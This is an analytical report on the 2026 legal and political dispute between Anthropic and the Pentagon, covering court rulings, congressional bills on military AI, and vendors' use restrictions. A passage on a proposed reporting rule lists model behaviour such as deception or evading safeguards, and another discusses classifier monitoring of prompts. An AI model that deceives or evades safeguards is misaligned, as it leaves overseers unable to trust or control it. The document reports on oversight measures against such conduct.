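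The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion from similar facts. Anthropic had told the court that Claude had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). If a military refuses every update, it stays independent of the supplier, but its model soon becomes outdated.

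The government is right that testing has limits. If a flaw appears in one in 100,000 requests, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of revealing it. Analysts who then sent the model a million requests would encounter it about ten times.

But this is true of any developer's model, as the government had conceded, so replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok would not remove the problem. The D.C. Circuit's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on secret tampering. Anthropic openly says that it trains its models to follow its own principles, and the Pentagon may not want a supplier's principles built into a military tool. But it is hard to call that a supply-chain risk when other suppliers also train their models to follow their own principles.

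### Missing notice and harmless error

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to warn people and hear their side before it takes away something they have a right to. Anthropic had no right to a Pentagon contract, but Judge Lin held that it had a right to be considered for government work like any other company, and that officials had taken that right away while publicly calling the company a danger to the country.

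An insult alone doesn't normally trigger the right to a hearing, but an insult combined with the loss of a legal right can. Judge Lin cited *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), about a law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and forbade anyone to sell them alcohol. The Supreme Court held that the people named had a protected interest, because the notice both shamed them and took away a legal right.

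The government can act first and hear objections later in an emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. Judge Lin found no emergency here. Secrecy did not justify acting first either, since the government filed all its evidence on the court's public docket. She also thought a hearing could have changed the result, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models.

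The Pentagon had also claimed urgency to justify skipping the advance notice in section 4713. Anthropic objected that the Pentagon was claiming this while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case. The government can answer that it could not replace Claude immediately but had reason to stop relying on it.

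The D.C. Circuit majority held that even if the Pentagon had been wrong to skip the notice, the error was harmless because an earlier chance to object would have made no difference. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had considered the reply before refusing to change his mind. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim, finding that the need to act quickly justified holding the hearing afterwards.

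Judge Lin applied a stricter version of the harmless error rule, under which a court may excuse a mistake only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the decision. The government argued that Hegseth was so committed to the designation that better procedure would not have changed it. She answered that he might have changed his mind with better information.

She drew support from the D.C. Circuit's own ruling of 18 August in a case brought by the Chinese sensor maker Hesai. The court had refused to presume that letting Hesai respond before the Pentagon's final decision would have made no difference. The September majority could distinguish the two cases by pointing out that Anthropic had already responded and failed. Still, a response is less useful after a decision than before it. Hegseth had told the public on 27 February that his decision was final, so by June he would have had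 to reverse himself publicly to accept Anthropic's objections.

Winning on the issue of notice may not help a company much. In the Hesai case, the court found a procedural error and sent the matter back to the Pentagon, but left the label in place. Judge Lin struck down the section 3252 designation because she found that it was also wrong in substance.

### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. A company that is not an "adversary" can still be "any person" who manipulates a product. Her ruling also could not bind the appeals court on section 4713, because Congress gave that court sole authority over it.

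The courts' disagreement over the Constitution is harder to explain, since the First and Fifth Amendments apply equally under both statutes. It is partly due to scope, since Judge Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an attempt to cut Anthropic off from private firms, while the appeals court reviewed an exclusion from one department's supply chain. But both designations rested on Michael's memorandum, and the courts drew different conclusions about why officials had acted.

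The table shows where each measure stood after the two rulings.

| Measure | Result | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Judge Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out | Civilian agencies may use Claude again but don't have to |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic | Judge Lin struck it down | Military contractors may use Claude for their other business |
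| Section 3252 designation | Judge Lin struck it down | It no longer excludes Anthropic from national security systems, but the other designation does |
| Section 4713 designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic from its systems, and contractors can't use it as a subcontractor on Pentagon work |

Judge Lin's ruling on Trump's order has small exceptions. She ruled in favour of a few bodies that had done nothing to carry out the order, such as the Social Security Administration and the National Endowment for the Arts. Her injunction also doesn't cover the Federal Housing Finance Agency when it acts as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

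Anthropic's win in California therefore changed little inside the Pentagon. It mattered most for civilian agencies and for contractors' private business, where the original measures had threatened much of Anthropic's revenue.

### The petition for rehearing and the Ninth Circuit

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said the ruling conflicted with Supreme Court precedent and with Judge Lin's decision. Anthropic argued in the petition that American companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges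 DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Henderson had raised the same worry, writing that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated" a threat itself.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. Frazier argued that Congress's statements about the law point to a different kind of threat. That argument carries most weight with judges willing to look beyond a statute's text, and such judges have become less common.

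Anthropic had far more outside support than the Pentagon. Before the September ruling, the court received fifteen briefs supporting the company, from groups including former judges, retired military officers, trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. In October, Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, joined former security officials and Catholic theologians in urging a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. They argued that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI and fits Catholic teaching.

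The only outside brief for the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Thayer had agreed with Judge Lin that officials can't end judicial review just by invoking national security, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought she had given too little weight to what the military must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on. This is a better argument for dropping Anthropic than for labelling it a risk, although the label also let the Pentagon remove Claude from its contractors' products.

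The full D.C. Circuit would rehear the case only if a majority of its active judges voted to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but they don't show how often it has refused. There were no reports of a decision on Anthropic's petition by early December. Agreeing to rehear the case would not by itself lift the designation, since the court had refused to suspend it in April.

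The government had appealed Judge Lin's temporary March injunction to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still on hold when she issued her final decision in August. Her permanent injunction replaced the temporary one, so the government would need to file a new appeal to get her decision reversed. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that it was expected to do so. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Judge Lin about retaliation, the two appeals courts would disagree about why the Pentagon acted, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

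### Which defences a vendor can use

A vendor's safest defence is to argue that an official has no legal power to do what he ordered. This argument defeated Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which the government did not try to justify in court. It doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it also protects the vendor's business with private customers, which may be worth more than its business with the Pentagon.

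A vendor that the Pentagon designates under section 3252 can argue that openly insisting on a contract term doesn't make it an adversary. Judge Lin accepted this argument and the D.C. Circuit did not object. But the Pentagon can avoid that argument by using section 4713 instead, which civilian agencies can also use. Any challenge would then go to the D.C. Circuit, where the September ruling is binding unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.

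Retaliation is a less predictable defence because it depends on what officials write down. Hegseth and Trump gave Anthropic unusually good evidence of it. A more careful official could designate a vendor in a memorandum that mentions only the contract term the vendor refused, and the vendor would struggle to prove another motive. A company that refuses in private has an even weaker case, because it has said little in public for the government to punish.

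The D.C. Circuit was also not persuaded by Anthropic's good intentions, its openness about its restrictions, or its inability to access a model after delivery. The missing notice did not help the company either, because the Pentagon later gave it a chance to object. Judge Lin accepted some of these arguments under section 3252, so they may still work for a vendor whose case is heard by a court in California.

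A company can't use any of these defences to force the Pentagon to buy its model or accept its terms. Judge Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Anthropic never claimed otherwise. Neither court decided whether the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare were reasonable. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to other companies' models, so winning that case would only have let Anthropic compete to get the work back.

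## Bills in Congress to limit the levers, 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the proposals its members made in response to the Anthropic dispute. A House committee voted down the proposal that would have most directly limited the government's levers. Limits on military AI had advanced furthest in the annual defence bill, but the House and Senate disagreed about how strict to make them.

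### A ban on retaliation

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, announced on 2 March that he would try to "prohibit agencies from retaliating against vendors and developers of high-risk technologies", according to his office's *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* (2026). He offered this as an amendment to the Defense Production Act. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported that the House Financial Services Committee was about to consider the DPA Modernization Act, a bill to update that law. The committee rejected the amendment by 25 votes to 16 on 4 March.

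Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) described the amendment as protecting firms that refuse to deploy high-risk products where they could harm US citizens. By that description, it would have protected a firm that bans mass surveillance of Americans more clearly than one that bans autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon would mostly use abroad.

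The First Amendment did not help Anthropic, because the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. Liccardo's proposed amendment would have helped by protecting the refusal itself, so a vendor would not have needed to prove that officials were punishing its speech. The proposal might not have stopped an order under the Defense Production Act, though, because an order to supply a product is not obviously retaliation.

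In committee, one member objected that Congress had no AI policy yet: "We haven't even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence as a body" (Briefly, *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*). A weightier objection is that any vendor the government dropped after a disagreement over terms could sue, and the agency would have to show that it had merely preferred another product.

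Some Republicans had reasons to dislike the designation too. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* pointed out that it conflicted with the party's usual view that regulating AI companies helps China. But published analyses of the two defence bills describe no limit on designating American companies. The Senate version has sections on information about supply-chain risk and on a new Pentagon cell to manage that risk.

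### The Defense Production Act after its deadline

The Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, which gave Congress a chance to restrict its use against AI vendors. The administration was still using the act in late October. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported a plan to use the act's funding to raise petrol and diesel output, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

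It is unclear whether Congress renewed the whole act, for how long, or on what terms. The spending suggests that the funding powers outlasted the deadline, but it is weaker evidence about Title I, the part that Hegseth threatened to use. There were no reports that Congress had barred the government from using the act to override a vendor's contract terms.

### Writing the disputed limits into law

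An "any lawful use" term permits only legal uses, so if Congress banned a use, every contract with that term would stop allowing it. The ban would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, even on classified networks where the vendor cannot see the prompts. A law against retaliation would protect a vendor that refuses to allow a use, but the Pentagon could still buy from a rival that agrees.

Democratic senators introduced several bills of this sort.

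| Bill | Sponsor and date | Main limits | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) | Elissa Slotkin, 17 March | No autonomous killing without human authorisation, no AI spying on Americans, no AI launch of nuclear weapons | In committee |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Kirsten Gillibrand, 2 June | Bans most fully autonomous weapons, mass domestic surveillance, and AI targeting or launch of nuclear weapons | In committee |
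| S. 4697 | Adam Schiff, 8 June | Safeguards on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance | In committee |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense (RAIDA) Act (S. 4707) | Chris Coons and Jack Reed, 8 June | Human judgement over force; review and testing of autonomous weapons and AI | In committee, but the Senate defence bill adopted much of its text |

Coons and Reed linked their bill to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies" (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). Gillibrand introduced her bill without co-sponsors. She planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill (Defense One, *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, 2026).

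Small differences in wording would change which weapons these bills cover. Schiff's bill, as published by U.S. Congress, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. Because of the "or", a weapon that found targets by itself but waited for a person to fire could count as autonomous. Gillibrand's bill explicitly allows semi-autonomous systems to track, identify and prioritise targets, and to defend against missiles, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The bill would also require senior officials to approve the most consequential uses and notify Congress.

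### The Senate and House defence bills

The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year, is one of the few bills that Congress treats as having to pass, so members add proposals to it that would probably fail alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal 2027 on 10 June, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's Republican majority accepted much of their text. Slotkin had told NOTUS that inclusion in the base text showed bipartisan agreement.

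The Senate text would require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to test such systems against adversaries that adapt, and keep a central record of failures and near misses. The same provisions urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Three proposed prohibitions matter most to an "any lawful use" term. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The military could not use AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

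Liang found the surveillance ban less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. Vague wording would leave the Pentagon's lawyers a lot of room to interpret the ban.

The Senate bill's limit on weapons is also weaker than it looks. Its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that the directive does not require a person to control the weapon manually. A commander can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The bill could therefore allow some of the lethal autonomous warfare that Anthropic's contract forbade.

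The House bill, H.R. 8800, leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The advocacy group ARI complained that the House had failed to strengthen the requirements for human oversight.

The table shows the most likely effect of each version on three uses that a vendor might object to.

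| Planned use | House bill | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the home and habits of every phone's owner from a file of American location records | No new ban reported | Probably illegal, as profiling people in the United States |
| Launch a drone that chooses and kills targets in an area picked by a commander | Depends on the Pentagon's updated policy | Legal if it meets the standards for judgement, supervision and testing |
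| Let a model decide to launch a nuclear weapon | No new ban reported | Illegal |

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that elected officials, not a supplier, should set limits on the military. That argument also supports these bills, because Congress would be setting the limits. A statute would apply equally to every vendor and stay in force under a new defence secretary. A company would also not have to choose between giving up its principles and being designated.

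The general idea has support inside the administration and the military. Vice President JD Vance urged graduates at the Air Force Academy to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare". Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said people need confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". Neither man was endorsing a particular bill in these remarks, which NOTUS reported.

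The Pentagon has said that its guidelines already prohibit using AI for mass surveillance or letting it decide on its own to kill someone, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. If so, a statute would mainly keep the department from changing those rules.

There are good reasons for flexibility. AI improves much faster than Congress amends laws, and a system that is too unreliable to use this year may be more accurate than a human operator in three years. When dozens of missiles are approaching a ship, nobody has time to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy defence secretary waive its review process for urgent military need, but the Senate bill does not say whether such waivers could continue.

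Most of the proposed limits are narrower than a general ban. In Responsible Statecraft, a critic named González called it "misleading" to suggest that the legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. Basumallik and colleagues suggested that Congress could keep a waiver and make strict rules expire after one or two years unless it renewed them, which would address much of the concern about outdated rules. But if a contract allowed "any lawful use", it would also permit any use the Pentagon had made legal through a waiver, so the vendor could not object to that use.

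The defence act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed before the dispute, requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the 2023 directive and to explain why. In early June Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, won an amendment to the Senate's defence bill that would write the 2023 directive into law. Small Wars Journal reported that the amendment would effectively override Trump's instruction if it survived. Kelly still voted against the bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost.

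### Reporting by large AI contractors

In October Gillibrand joined Jim Banks, a Republican, in proposing the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would require the Pentagon to collect far more information about the companies whose most advanced models it uses. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that the bill would cover companies that meet certain conditions, including having Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million.

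The bill closely resembles section 1634 of the Senate defence bill, published in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). That section covers contractors that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or that use a model from a developer that has. A firm like Palantir would therefore have to report on another company's model inside its own product. Contractors would have to:

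- describe how they vet staff, and who can access model weights
- report thefts, tampering and other serious incidents
- disclose worrying behaviour by a model, such as deception or evading safeguards
- certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate
- notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of learning about an acute national security risk

Banks said the Pentagon needed this visibility "to stop insider threats". The reports would address the concern behind the designation, which was that a supplier might secretly tamper with its model. A vendor could cite them as a less intrusive measure than exclusion, but the Pentagon could also use them as evidence for a designation. Companies might reasonably worry about sharing so many details of their security, though section 1634 requires procedures to protect trade secrets.

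These duties would require vendors to give the Pentagon information, but would not limit how the Pentagon uses a model. An analyst could still use a model for mass surveillance even if the model was secure and the vendor had reported everything required.

The fiscal 2026 defence act already requires some oversight of the models themselves. A Pentagon team has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, so the requirement could exclude a powerful model that only a small targeting team uses.

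### Where the defence bill stood in December

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 44 votes to 12, with only Democrats opposed. The full House had passed the bill by mid-October. The Senate committee approved its own version by 18 votes to 9. That version stalled on the Senate floor on 14 July, when a motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026).

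On 6 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described the House and Senate as working to reconcile their versions of the act. The Washington Sun reported that, as of 3 December, Congress was still weighing additions such as stricter controls on chip exports. Negotiators could keep the Senate's prohibitions, adopt the House's instruction to update Pentagon policy, or drop both. Any stand-alone bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

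## Which use restrictions survived, company by company

Congress had not written the disputed limits into law by early December 2026, so any limit on the Pentagon beyond existing law depended on what AI developers had kept in their own terms. A use restriction can survive in three senses:

- It survives on paper if the words remain in the company's policy.
- It is binding if a current contract obliges the government to follow it.
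- It is effective if it changes what the government does with the model.

Before the dispute, Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon included two binding restrictions, but nobody outside the Pentagon could tell whether they were effective. Amodei said they had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The Pentagon may never have wanted to do what the restrictions banned, its planners may have avoided it because of the contract, or an analyst may have done it without Anthropic finding out.

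The table applies the three senses to the main developers and to the other companies that signed Pentagon agreements in 2026.

| Company | On paper | Binding on the Pentagon | Effective | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, and its public policy is stricter than its old Pentagon terms | No, since the Pentagon stopped using Claude | Only in keeping Claude out of such work | The public policy in full; the two bans through court records |
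| OpenAI | Yes, as three "red lines" | Yes, though partly tied to existing law | Possibly, through OpenAI's own monitoring | Extracts from the February agreement and March amendment |
| Google | As a general commitment | Doubtful | Probably little | A company statement; the contract terms only from reports |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | None known for this work | None known | None known | Reports of an "any lawful use" term |
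| Meta | Llama's 2024 terms ban military use but exempt American defence agencies | No | No | The policy; Meta was not in the May 2026 agreements |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | None known for this work | None known beyond "lawful operational use" | Unknown | A Pentagon press release |
| Reflection | It had not released a model by July 2026 | None known beyond "lawful operational use" | Unknown | The same press release |

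### OpenAI's agreement

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" the company's concerns, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI made a deal for classified networks three days later, on the day Trump and Hegseth cut Anthropic off. But OpenAI listed much the same concerns in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), where it ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

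The contract is less absolute than that list. It lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused, but adds conditions. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

That condition restricts the Pentagon only where another rule already does, and the main such rule is Directive 3000.09. A drone that picks its own targets in an area chosen by a commander could comply with the directive, and therefore with this clause. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, as the court described it, did not depend on Pentagon policy.

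The original surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the Fourth Amendment, several surveillance laws and Pentagon directives. The Intercept (2026) reported that after widespread criticism of the vague terms, Altman said OpenAI had quickly negotiated stricter ones.

The amendment to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, published on 2 March, says the company's system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. It adds that this rules out deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services without a new agreement.

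The sentence on purchased data is the strongest restriction in any of the published terms. The Defense Intelligence Agency already bought Americans' location records without a warrant and considered this legal, so a clause that only repeated the law would not have stopped the practice. Read plainly, the amended contract forbids using OpenAI's models to track Americans with such records, even if the Pentagon's lawyers consider such tracking legal.

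The Pentagon still has two ways to read the amendment narrowly. The ban opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean it covers only unlawful surveillance. OpenAI could answer that this reading would make the sentence on purchased data pointless, and courts generally try to give every term in a contract some effect. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a bigger gap. If an analyst uses a model to search foreign messages and the model also summarises hundreds of Americans' replies, the Pentagon can say it did not set out to monitor them.

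### Whether a term tied to existing law restricts anything

Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) argued in a July letter to Hegseth that any standard allowing all lawful uses "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. She pointed out that the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data, and that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons.

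OpenAI says the clauses do more than repeat the law. If the Pentagon broke them, the company could end the contract, a remedy it might not have for a breach of the law alone. OpenAI also says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would still have to meet the current standards even if Congress or Hegseth loosened them.

The published extracts only partly support that second claim. They cite Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence that requires testing of autonomous systems. The clause on human control refers to what "Department policy requires" and gives no date. The extracts cite the surveillance laws by the years Congress passed them, as lawyers usually do even when a law has since been amended. Other parts of the contract may freeze the rules more clearly, but OpenAI has not published them.

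This became a practical question in June, when Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. If a new version required less human control, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 version still governed its models, and the Pentagon could reply that the clause refers to whichever version is current.

OpenAI relies more on technical control than Anthropic could. It runs the models in the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, including classifiers, programs that flag or block certain requests. OpenAI engineers with security clearances also help the government use the system. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It said other companies had instead loosened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of Claude Gov.

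Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in his February memo to staff. The scale of military use is one reason for doubt. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that staff entered tens of millions of prompts on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in five months. If classified use reached 30 million prompts over the same period, that would be about 200,000 a day. Checking them all would take more than 400 engineers, each reading one prompt a minute for eight hours. OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, which may not be able to determine from a list of coordinates whether the people being tracked are American.

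OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only contract excludes. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that loses its radio link or has to react in a fraction of a second. It matters less for choosing targets hours before an attack, since a model in the cloud could draw up the list and send it to the weapons.

OpenAI's classifiers would best enforce a red line if they could block requests that the Pentagon considers lawful. But the D.C. Circuit has since held that Anthropic manipulated its product by training Claude to refuse tasks. The classifiers would deny the user a function in much the same way, so OpenAI's discretion depends partly on whether the Pentagon will tolerate refusals.

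### Google's looser terms

Google amended an existing Pentagon contract on 27 April to make its Gemini models available on classified networks. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that more than 560 employees had published a letter that day urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse this kind of work.

Google's terms are known mainly from a report by The Information, which cited an unnamed source. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". The two sides also agree in it that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and ...", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. But the same unnamed source said Google had no veto over how the government used its models.

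Google's reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's in three ways. "Should not" may express a shared view rather than a duty. The phrase about human oversight can apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the Pentagon could profile millions of Americans as long as an official supervised the work. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it controls its own.

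A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against both uses without appropriate human oversight. Alexander Turner, the Google DeepMind scientist who later resigned over the deal, called the contract's wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If the report is accurate, Turner's description is roughly right, but outsiders can't check it because the full contract is classified.

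Google kept one limit that needs no contract clause when it withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February. A company can decline to build a particular weapon whatever its other contracts allow, but that doesn't stop the Pentagon from using a general model the company has already supplied to help someone else build that weapon.

### xAI and the May agreements

xAI agreed in February to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems, shortly before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, described its agreement, like OpenAI's and Google's, as allowing "any lawful use". There are no reports of xAI seeking an exception for surveillance or weapons.

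On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements covered networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 networks hold information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026).

Some of the eight companies could not restrict much. Amazon and Microsoft were supplying computing infrastructure, according to Curry. A cloud provider may run a model whose restrictions come from another company. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public.

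The announcement gave no terms beyond "lawful operational use". In her July letter, Warren said the Pentagon had given Congress no further details despite earlier requests. She requested the full contracts and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower wording that it had not offered Anthropic. She also asked whether the terms OpenAI agreed to in February still applied.

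OpenAI said in March that its services would not go to the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, but the Pentagon said the May agreements would support "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise operations". Both statements could be true if OpenAI supplies only other parts of the department, but a new agreement could also have ended the exclusion.

The Pentagon said it wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one. According to a New York Times report that Warren quoted, officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations about the "any lawful use" standard. Both aims are plausible, because having more suppliers makes the Pentagon more resilient and weakens the bargaining position of any one company that refuses a term.

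### Three uses under three sets of terms

The table compares Anthropic's former terms with the known terms for OpenAI and Google. It gives the most likely reading of each, and the Google column is based on press reports.

| Planned use | Anthropic's former Pentagon terms | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the home and habits of every phone's owner from purchased American location records | Forbidden | Forbidden on a plain reading | Possibly allowed with human oversight |
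| Let a drone choose and kill targets in an area picked by a commander | Forbidden | Allowed if Pentagon policy does not require human control, though cloud-only access makes it harder | Allowed with "appropriate" human oversight |
| Search foreign messages that include some Americans' replies | Probably allowed as foreign intelligence analysis | Probably allowed, since the Americans are not the target, but not for the NSA without a new agreement | Probably allowed |

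OpenAI came close to Anthropic's position on surveillance but not on weapons. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" term and avoided a public dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had been unable to reach the same deal. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### Anthropic's policy in December 2026

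Since the dispute began, Anthropic has revised its public *Usage Policy* (2026), announcing the new version on 8 October and putting it into effect on 12 November. It contains neither the phrase "mass surveillance" nor "lethal autonomous". The two restrictions were in a separate policy for the Pentagon, so the missing phrases don't mean that Anthropic dropped them. There is no public sign that it has, and in October the company was still fighting the designation that followed its refusal.

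The public policy is stricter on both subjects. It forbids putting weapons on drones and developing or operating weapons software, including software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also forbids tracking people without their consent, whether live or "through analysis of previously collected data". The Pentagon's terms probably allowed it to use Claude to trace a single phone belonging to a suspected spy, but an ordinary customer could not do this.

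Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes clarify existing rules and draw on misuse the company had seen in weapons development and surveillance. The update also dropped a general ban on personalised appeals to voters, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announces another change, meant to prevent new ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

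The most important part of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for governments is an exception allowing the company to sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. Anthropic could therefore offer the Pentagon its old terms again, or agree to weaker ones, without changing the published policy.

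As of December, Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons did not bind the Pentagon, which had said it no longer used the company's products. The restrictions had kept Claude out of both uses only in the sense that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude entirely.

### What limited the pressure

Other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's technology even while the Pentagon was removing it. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

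The court cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it. Weeks earlier, NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services, but a court order had since blocked Trump's instruction to civilian agencies, so NASA was free to resume use. The NSA's use is more surprising, because the Pentagon's section 4713 designation was still in force. The terms of the NSA's use are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance applied to an agency whose main work is intercepting communications.

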